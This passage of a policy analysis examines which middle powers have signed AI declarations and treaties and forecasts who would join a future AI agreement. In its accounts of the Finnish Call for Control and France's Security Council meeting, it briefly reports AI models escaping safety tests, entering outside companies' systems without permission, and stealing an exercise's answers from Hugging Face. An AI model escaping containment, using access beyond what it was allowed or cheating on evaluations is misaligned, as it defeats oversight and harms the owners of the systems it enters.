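A lot depends on how much better the best systems are than cheap or freely available ones, a gap Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the gap stays small, a state that loses access to the best models can switch to others, as Europeans could in June. If it grows while progress is fast, Washington will have more reason to restrict access, and a state that makes something the American companies cannot do without will be in the best position to resist. Leicht expects the gap to widen, but Shamir thinks it is unlikely to widen much in the near term.

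On either view, a national model well behind the frontier has limited value as a substitute. If the gap is small, free models would do the same job, and if it is large, the national model would be too weak. Such a model is most useful as insurance in case foreign developers stop releasing their models freely, and as a way to keep skilled people in the country. These are reasonable grounds for spending a few billion euros, but weaker grounds for trying to match the United States.

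Leicht's strategy would not necessarily make a treaty easier to join. A government that followed it would have few large training runs of its own to give up, but it might depend on rent from American companies that carry them out. The UAE is the clearest example, because its Abu Dhabi campus is largely for American tenants, and a halt to large training runs could leave much of it idle.

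## What middle powers have signed and refused on AI

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a halt to large training runs. The texts governments have considered up to December 2026 are much milder, and only one of them is a treaty. They still give some evidence of how nine middle powers (France, India, Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the UAE) respond when another government proposes an AI agreement. If legal obligation is what deters these states, they should all have signed the voluntary texts and hesitated over the treaty.

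### The declaration that everyone signed

India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency that finances farming as endorsers of the final declaration. The countries include all nine middle powers, the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

The declaration requires almost nothing of its signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments mostly "take note" of platforms for sharing AI tools, research and training materials. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and they promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". The text doesn't mention frontier models, limits on training or incident reporting.

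It is hard to think of a government action that would violate this declaration. India got the United States and China to endorse it, but it contains nothing that either would object to. The long list of endorsements is therefore very weak evidence of how many states would accept limits on AI.

### The Call for Control

Seven months later Finland and Norway led a more demanding statement. In the summer of 2026, AI models had broken out of safety tests and into real companies' systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites such incidents as a reason to act. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international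 institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Finnish list of 21 September has leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Of the nine middle powers, only Canada and the UAE appear on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and neither had the United States or China. Israel, South Korea and Brazil are also missing from the list.

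The Call has no legal force, and American and Chinese companies would do most of the testing it asks for. That fits the argument that states behind the frontier have good reason to promote limits on the leaders. But Japan, South Korea and Brazil are also behind the frontier, so by that argument they should have signed too.

A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, especially since others can still endorse the statement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. A government with its own plan may not want to endorse another's. France also had a plan, which it carried out two days later.

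### France's meetings

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). In July, OpenAI models had got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission. Both developers had promised to make their models more secure before these incidents. Barrot summoned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to answer questions before the Council.

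A Council debate does not in itself bind any state. Barrot presents the meeting as the first stage of an international regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible".

President Macron followed it on 9 November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, signed it and promised outside testing and a means of shutting down their models. Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but that neither the United States nor China signed.

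CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call was too weak, and the criticism seems fair. The signatories set no common limit on how much risk a model may pose, so a company could test its model, find it dangerous by someone else's standard and release it without breaking its commitments. However, the Call brought in companies that train frontier models, which the Finnish and Norwegian statement had not tried to do.

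Six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. France's statement was close in substance to the Call for Control, which all of them except France had signed in September.

The Paris Call lists the earlier statement among the efforts it builds on, so France probably had no great objection to its content. French governments have often cared who was running the talks, as when France left its seat empty at Geneva in the 1960s. A more mundane explanation for 2026 is that French officials were already busy preparing the Council meeting when the Finnish text was circulated.

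### A treaty waiting for members

The only treaty in this record is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2025).

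The convention binds its members rather loosely. A member must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention does not cover national defence or limit how capable a model may be.

Israel and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. None of the four has ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which covers France although France has not signed separately. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and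 so far the EU's is the only one.

Ratifying required little change from the EU, because it declared that it would carry out its duties towards private companies through the AI Act, which was already law. The harder decision had come earlier, when France accepted binding duties for model developers in the Act after first opposing them.

Israel has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but not ratified it, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have also signed without ratifying, so the delay is not peculiar to Israel. Two years is also not a long wait, since West Germany took more than five to ratify the NPT. India, South Korea, Brazil and the UAE have not signed, but that does not mean they have refused. The Council of Europe says that countries from all over the world will be able to join once the convention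 is in force.

### Pax Silica and the French objection

The United States launched Pax Silica at the end of 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models for AI. It had 24 signatories by September 2026. The declaration is not legally binding, so joining requires no ratification, but France resisted it more than any other AI text covered here.

On 27 March 2026 the EU's member states met to let the European Commission negotiate entry to Pax Silica. France would have voted against, and the decision was postponed, according to sources quoted in Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. French diplomats disputed that France was alone, saying that seven other states also wanted clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). In public, France portrayed the alliance as an attempt to colonise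 Europe and as a contradiction of the EU's own policy of technological sovereignty, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

France resisted only briefly. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that France wanted a clear steering role for the member states and that the Commission gave guarantees about this. On 3 June the member states approved entry without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026)). The EU joined in late June, around the time the American order cutting off access to Anthropic's newest models ended.

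France's objection is the closest parallel in the AI record to the autonomy doctrine of the 1960s. France stood to lose nothing tangible, but it objected to terms that others had written and would not discuss. De Gaulle's successors maintained a similar objection to the NPT for more than two decades, whereas Macron's government dropped this one in about ten weeks in return for assurances about procedure.

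France may have had a point about the terms. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment, and that they cannot combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it. The immediate target was evidently a new Chinese organisation, but the draft never mentions China, and Brookings notes that the wording could equally cover a project that middle powers set up among themselves.

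### India between two blocs

That Chinese organisation is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. Its stated purpose is to provide a permanent institution for global dialogue and cooperation on AI governance. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, reports that many of India's partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies joined but India did not. It suggests security concerns and India's wider alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could end up isolated. Kazakhstan has shown that a state can belong to both camps, at least for now, by joining WAICO and signing Pax Silica. It also signed the Call for Control.

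India chose the American side. It had already joined Pax Silica, and on 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The ten governments call economic security fundamental to national security and agree to protect sensitive technology from unauthorised access and misuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission may follow. For now the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily calls the group "an exclusive small circle" and says it is blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend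 of AI Cooperation* (2026)).

Part of the San Francisco Declaration's appeal to India may be membership in an exclusive group. After 2008 India joined three export control groups while staying outside the NPT, and each put it among the states that control access to a technology. The declaration offers much the same position, because India has to help keep sensitive technology away from others but accepts no limits on what it builds itself.

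Seven weeks before signing, India had defended national control over AI, a principle that sounds less accommodating. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September, according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He meant that countries should decide for themselves which models to develop and how to use them. He tied this to a familiar Indian complaint about rank, saying that the post-1945 order was giving way and that decisions could not exclude "large sections of humanity". Three days earlier, France had put AI on the Security Council's agenda, using the kind of permanent seat that India has long wanted.

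Jaishankar had also warned that week that AI must not create new divides, and he urged developing countries to make their concerns heard (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026)). The Call for Control tried to meet this worry by promising stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI, but India still did not sign.

It is unclear how strictly India would apply the principle. Read literally, it would rule out giving any foreign body a say over which models Indian companies may train. But Jaishankar stated it in a speech in the annual debate, not in a negotiation, and attached no proposal to it. India has also accepted intrusive rules that applied equally to everyone, such as inspections of its chemical plants.

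### Military AI

India and Israel have been most reluctant about agreements on military uses of AI, even voluntary ones. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in The Hague in 2023, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The third summit's outcome document (REAIM, 2026) invites states to review new weapons for legality, keep records that would show who was responsible for a decision, and ensure that AI supports human judgement rather than replacing it. States are to share information only "where consistent with national security", and other measures to build trust are voluntary.

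The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. India, Israel, Brazil and the UAE did not endorse it. Pakistan did, so India was not simply waiting for its rival to go first.

States have a longer record on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India voted against and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The resolution only stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report. Support has stayed at about the same level since. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a stronger text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN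 General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It called on the states discussing the subject in Geneva to complete the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. In the latest vote, apparently in autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus. In earlier debates Indian diplomats argued that this was the proper forum and that binding rules would be premature. Israel has preferred the same forum and maintained that the existing law of war already covers such weapons. Both positions have some merit, since the states that make these weapons take part in the Geneva talks. But consensus gives every member a veto, and India used the same kind of veto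 against the test ban in 1996.

The members met again in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. After a night of bargaining, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, said Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Rauf thinks states wanting a treaty may eventually negotiate one elsewhere, as others did to ban cluster bombs.

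In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear weapons systems that use AI. France, Britain, Israel, the United States and Russia were among the nine against, according to the United Nations record. France and Britain had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, so they were presumably refusing to let the Assembly tell them how to run their arsenals, much as France stayed out of a treaty against seabed weapons that nobody had deployed.

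### Sorting the record by cost

The table covers the six texts that have a clear list of signatories. A "no" means only that the state was not on the list.

| State | New Delhi declaration | Call for Control | Paris Call | Council of Europe convention | San Francisco Declaration | Military AI summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | No | Yes | Through the EU | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
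| Israel | Yes | No | No | Signed, not ratified | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | No | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

As the simple theory predicts, all nine states endorsed the text with the least substance, and none has individually ratified the only treaty. But the theory fails for the other four texts. All four are voluntary, yet the number of the nine states that signed each one ranges from two to six. Legal form can't explain this variation, so the states must have been weighing something else.

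One possible explanation is what each sponsor can offer. Six of the nine signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose sponsor controls the supply of advanced chips. Only two signed the Call for Control and two the Paris Call, which came from governments with much less to offer. Five of the six San Francisco signatories signed neither call, perhaps because they saw no gain in irritating an American president who opposes global rules. Washington cannot have forbidden it, though, since Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration.

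Whether an agreement is legally binding is also a poor measure of how much it constrains its members. A state with decent AI laws might have to change very little to join the Council of Europe's convention, which is binding. Pax Silica is not binding, but if Washington enforces anything like the draft letter, a member could lose the freedom to join other groups and would face a threat to its chip supply if it disobeyed.

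A text's subject also affects whether states endorse it. India and Israel endorsed a voluntary text on sharing the benefits of AI but not one on its military use. Both have armed forces that expect to need these systems. The two states may also fear that voluntary principles will become law, as many supporters of the principles hope. Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons before anyone had drafted them. Its opposition is the best evidence in the record that states resist texts that come close to a capability they already value, and it concerns weapons, where the nuclear precedents should apply most directly.

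Brazil signed only the New Delhi declaration. This may reflect the same resentment of unequal rules that kept it out of the NPT for thirty years, or its foreign ministry may have had other priorities. The list of signatories is consistent with both explanations, so missing signatures are weak evidence of a country's motives. Verdier's data on the NPT had the same problem.

Middle powers' willingness to accept limits on frontier models remains almost untested. None of the six texts would have stopped any of the nine states from training a model, buying a chip or building a data centre. Canada and the UAE asked for mandatory testing and a possible international institution when neither country had to submit a model to such an institution.

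## Predicting who would join an AI agreement, and on what terms

Middle powers have not yet had to accept or refuse a real limit on frontier models, so forecasts of what they would do have to rely on comparisons. People often forecast by analogy, but they tend to stop looking once they find a comparison that suits them. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether a stricter procedure would produce better forecasts.

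### How accurate forecasts by analogy are

For *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert had predicted something else.

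Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, and those using the structured procedure 46 per cent. Experts who thought of at least two analogies were right 56 per cent of the time, rising to 60 per cent if they also had direct experience of the closest one. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that their own analogies did not support. A quarter of these predictions were right, whereas predictions based on the analogies would have been right in 45 per cent of the cases.

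Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the procedure's accuracy ranged from 8 per cent for the takeover to 92 per cent for the dam, which was the only dispute between states. That is mildly encouraging, but none of the conflicts was about joining a treaty, and the experts did not have to predict timing. Experts who recalled several analogies may also have known more to begin with.

The result also depends on how the forecaster describes the problem. Green and Armstrong later applied their procedure to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013). Calling the subject an alarm invites comparisons with false alarms, just as calling an AI agreement arms control invites comparisons with nuclear weapons.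 A forecaster who treated the agreement as product safety would choose other precedents and probably expect more states to join.

So forecasts based on a handful of nuclear cases can, at best, be correct about half the time. The experiments also suggest using more than one precedent and being slow to override them.

### Seven states and four agreements

The table assumes that the United States and China have accepted the agreement and are urging others to join, but are offering them nothing beyond its terms. It also assumes that conditions are otherwise those of December 2026. In the two-class treaty, only the United States and China may train the largest models.

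A state joins if it ratifies within two years of the treaty's opening for signature, and delays if it has only signed by then. It partially adheres if it stays outside the treaty but accepts some of the rules, and refuses if it stays outside and accepts none. High confidence means roughly a 75 per cent chance of being right, medium 55 per cent and low 40 per cent. A blind guess among the four outcomes would be right 25 per cent of the time. Every entry is an inference from the nuclear cases and from what these states have signed on AI, not a finding from any source.

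| State | Reporting and shared testing | Binding evaluation on equal terms | Two-class treaty | Halt above a training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Join: wants to lead the talks (high) | Delay: autonomy (medium) | Refuse: autonomy (medium) | Delay: new computing capacity (low) |
| India | Join: equal terms, little to lose (medium) | Partial adherence: foreign veto (low) | Partial adherence: rank (medium) | Refuse: leaders keep their head start (low) |
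| Israel | Delay: military secrecy (medium) | Delay: military secrecy (medium) | Partial adherence: unmet threat (low) | Delay: unmet threat (low) |
| Britain | Join: wants to lead the talks (high) | Join: access to models (medium) | Join: privileged access (low) | Join: few large training runs of its own (low) |
| Japan | Join: little to lose (high) | Delay: trade secrets (medium) | Delay: wants guaranteed supplies (low) | Delay: new computing capacity (low) |
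| South Korea | Join: little to lose (high) | Join: pressure from its supplier (low) | Delay: strong domestic developers (medium) | Delay: chip exports (low) |
| UAE | Join: access to models (high) | Join: chip supply (medium) | Join: chip supply (medium) | Delay: income from data centres (low) |

If these confidence levels are right, about 15 of the 28 forecasts will be correct, whereas blind guessing would get 7 right. The errors would probably come in groups. For example, if the US government did not care whether other countries joined, most of the forecasts based on access and chips would fail together.

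Britain's row is the most favourable to an agreement. Britain has had privileged access to American AI, as it once did to American nuclear help. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it and publish an evaluation, while most governments had no access. A state that expects to be an exception has less reason to object to an agreement that places it in the lower class. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

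The UAE has been more willing than most countries to sign international texts on AI. In November it joined a French declaration on protecting children from untested models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). It would find a halt to frontier AI development harder to accept, because its Abu Dhabi campus needs tenants.

Confidence is low for every state in the last column because the closest precedents had different outcomes. France signed the nuclear test ban, India refused to sign it, and Japan accepted the naval limits of 1922 but later abandoned them.

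### Three forecasts worked through

The participation condition compares what a state gains by joining with what it loses. A forecaster who scores each term in the condition before the state decides has to say in advance which concession would matter. The scores below are guesses on a scale from 0 to 5. The third column covers binding limits on military AI, which are not in the grid.

| Term | France and binding evaluation | India and a two-class treaty | Israel and limits on military use |
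|---|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Side benefits | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Standing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total gains** | **8** | **4** | **2** |
| Lost capability | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Exposure to inspection | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Lost markets | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost rank | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total losses** | **9** | **10** | **12** |
| **Balance** | **−1** | **−6** | **−10** |

Binding evaluation would give France test results that it cannot demand from American companies today. But France would get some of the protection without joining, because the American models tested for members would mostly be the same ones sold in France. If it joined, it would mainly lose the final say over what Mistral may release. French governments since de Gaulle have objected to that kind of foreign veto.

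The Paris Call of November 2026 suggests the terms on which France would join. Its signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would also oversee compliance, and to publish only "non-sensitive findings" from their evaluations (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). If a French or European body tested French models and the international body checked those tests, much as the IAEA does with Euratom, France's score for lost capability might fall to 2 and its score for exposure to 1, which would bring the balance to +2. French companies already have binding duties under the EU's AI Act, so a treaty on those terms would require little more of them.

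India would gain little from a two-class treaty. China could keep training models, and India can already buy most of the American models the treaty would promise it. India's largest loss would be in rank, but removing that loss would still leave the balance at −1, because India would be giving up an option that China kept. Letting India qualify for the upper class would help more. If that reduced the loss of capability to 0 and the loss of rank to 1, the balance would be +1.

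The forecast of partial adherence assumes that Washington would offer India a separate arrangement, as it did on nuclear trade in 2005. Such an offer is less certain than India's refusal to join. Washington made the nuclear exception in large part because of its rivalry with China. A treaty run jointly by the United States and China would suggest that this rivalry had eased, and Washington might then see less need to please India.

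Israel would almost certainly refuse binding limits on military AI. It would not trust Iran to keep them, and inspectors could learn how its forces choose targets. Even without inspections, the balance would be −5. Israel seems likely to change its answer only if the threat from Iran became much smaller or the United States made a demand backed by arms supplies. Washington is unlikely to make that demand while it opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. At most, Israel might make a promise in its own wording and keep the right to interpret it, as it did in the 1960s when it pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East.

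A balance also shows how wrong the scores would have to be to reverse each forecast. An error of two points would be enough for France, but it would take seven for India and eleven for Israel. A modest change in the agreement's text or in French politics could therefore overturn the prediction that France would delay.

### How the pace of AI progress changes the forecast

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment described four possible futures for middle powers: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. The four differ in how fast frontier models improve and in how large the frontier premium is, meaning those models' lead over cheap or free alternatives.

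In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the gap between the best systems and the rest is large. Developers learn to stop competitors from training weaker models on their models' outputs, and the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. The Carnegie researchers see the order of June 2026 as an early sign of this. Access to the best systems would then be worth more, so Japan might accept a two-class treaty fairly quickly. France would resent the treaty even more but find it harder to refuse. But a US government that far ahead would have little reason to offer one.

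If progress is fast but the gap is small, presumably the Transform or Die scenario, the United States would gain little leverage by offering or withholding access to its models. A two-class treaty would be nearly unenforceable. A halt would need many more members, because many states could continue development alone, yet its sponsors would have little to offer them. France, Japan and South Korea would be more likely to refuse a halt unless the dangers had frightened them too.

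Slow progress with a large gap seems to match Tiered Access and most resembles the nuclear trade of the 1970s. Suppliers could reward good conduct with better models, and governments would have time to bargain over terms. Japan and South Korea would probably delay and then join, as they did with the NPT. If progress is slow but the gap is small, as in Adopt for Advantage, reporting and shared testing would still attract members, but few governments would see the point of a halt.

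At the end of 2026 progress is fast and the gap is modest, so the second of these futures is closest. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the best freely available models are Chinese. But how much the gap matters to a state also depends on what it wants to do with AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the frontier. A country's finance ministry could manage with a free model while its cyber defence agency could not, so the two might give their government different advice about a treaty.

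### Concessions and their costs

The Antarctic Treaty has ranks of membership, and India joined after earning a place in the upper one. An AI treaty could similarly admit any state to its upper rank once the state met published standards. Those standards should probably concern safety and security, since a test based on model size would encourage states to train larger models to qualify. Each admission would add another developer of the most dangerous models. It would also slow decisions, which is why Scher and colleagues want few parties on their council.

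Access to reactors and fuel helped bring South Korea and Japan into the NPT, and access to models and chips could help bring states into an AI treaty. But these benefits can also help a state develop what the treaty is meant to restrain. South Korea wanted its Canadian reactor partly as a source of plutonium, and a state with access to a strong AI model can use that model's outputs to train one of its own.

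A promise of access is also hard to guarantee. Forethought, a research group, considers a bargain in which allies supply the United States with chips in return for frontier models. The allies might worry that Washington would end the arrangement once superintelligence had made it too powerful to need them. The group suggests giving them kill switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. An American government is very unlikely to agree to this. Storing copies of the models in member states would be a milder guarantee, but someone could steal the copies.

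Protecting trade secrets helped bring West Germany and Japan into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would probably bring more states into an AI agreement than any other single concession, because France, Japan and South Korea all have companies to protect. But the same protections left inspectors with few ways to find Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. The risk of missing a violation would be greater with AI, because a secret training run could finish within weeks.

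The test ban treaty cannot take effect until every state on a named list ratifies it, which let India block it and also gave India a grievance. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this by requiring a set number of ratifications, from any states. Under that rule, an AI treaty could take effect before a capable state had joined, and its members would bear the treaty's burdens while that state caught up. One compromise would be to require ratification by states that together hold a large share of the world's advanced chips. The treaty would still need the United States in practice, but no middle power could block it alone.

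Easier exit terms would address objections like Abba Eban's to a long commitment. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke's proposal requires four months' notice, less than roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey. But great powers use exit clauses too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. If a middle power secured easier exit terms, the states it most wanted to restrain could use them too.

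Most of these concessions reduce the restraint that members can expect from one another, and that restraint is one of the reasons to join. A treaty that included all five might be acceptable to every state but too weak to be useful to any of them.

### Whether dependence on American chips makes refusal impossible

All of this may overstate how much choice middle powers have. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise expects rapid progress in AI to frustrate ambitions for autonomy. If Washington can cut off a country's chip supply, that country's doctrines and grievances might not matter.

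The objection is strongest for a treaty that the United States and China sponsor together, because a holdout could not buy from one what the other refused to sell. It is also strong for the UAE, which has already changed its policy to keep American supplies. But the supplier has to be willing to use its leverage. Nixon could have withheld the Phantoms from Israel but chose not to, and in November 2026 President Trump was arguing against global AI regulation.

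Threats to cut off chips also work slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. Japan's planned Noetra cluster could complete a frontier-sized training run long before a ban on new sales had much effect. Some middle powers could also retaliate. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, for example, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The Carnegie research treats this kind of leverage as valuable in almost every future it examines.

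Even when pressure works, it may produce a signature without compliance, as it did at first in South Korea. Pressure can also persuade a government to become less dependent. Chatham House warned on 3 June 2026 that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later Washington cut off access for its allies along with everyone else.

Dependence therefore makes open refusal rarer, and the grid has two refusals and eleven delays. A dependent state is more likely to sign, postpone ratification and ask for better terms. If the agreement is to halt training, delay could be almost as damaging as refusal, since the state could keep training in the meantime.

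### Events that would prove the forecasts wrong

Half of the grid concerns a two-class treaty or a halt, and perhaps nobody will ever formally propose either. Every event in the table except India's acceptance of a lower class could happen without such a treaty or a halt, and several could happen by 2030.

| Event | What it would contradict |
|---|---|
| The G20 agrees a text on incident reporting in 2027 with American support, and India or South Korea refuses to endorse it | That states readily join when they have little to lose |
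| The United States signs the Paris Call, and Japan and South Korea are still outside a year later | That they stayed out partly to avoid annoying Washington |
| France ratifies, within two years, a treaty that lets a body outside Europe block the release of a French model | That autonomy still decides French policy |
| India accepts a lower class of membership without special terms | That rank keeps India out |
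| India refuses binding evaluation even though Indian officials would do the testing and every state would follow the same rules | That equal terms and national control would satisfy India |
| Britain and Japan ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention by 2030 and Israel does not | That military secrecy explains Israel's delays, since the convention excludes national defence |
| The Geneva talks produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028, and Israel ratifies it within two years while still in conflict with Iran | That an unmet threat rules out such limits |
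| Washington threatens to withhold chips from several states over an AI agreement, and all of them ratify and comply within a year | That dependent states can still delay |
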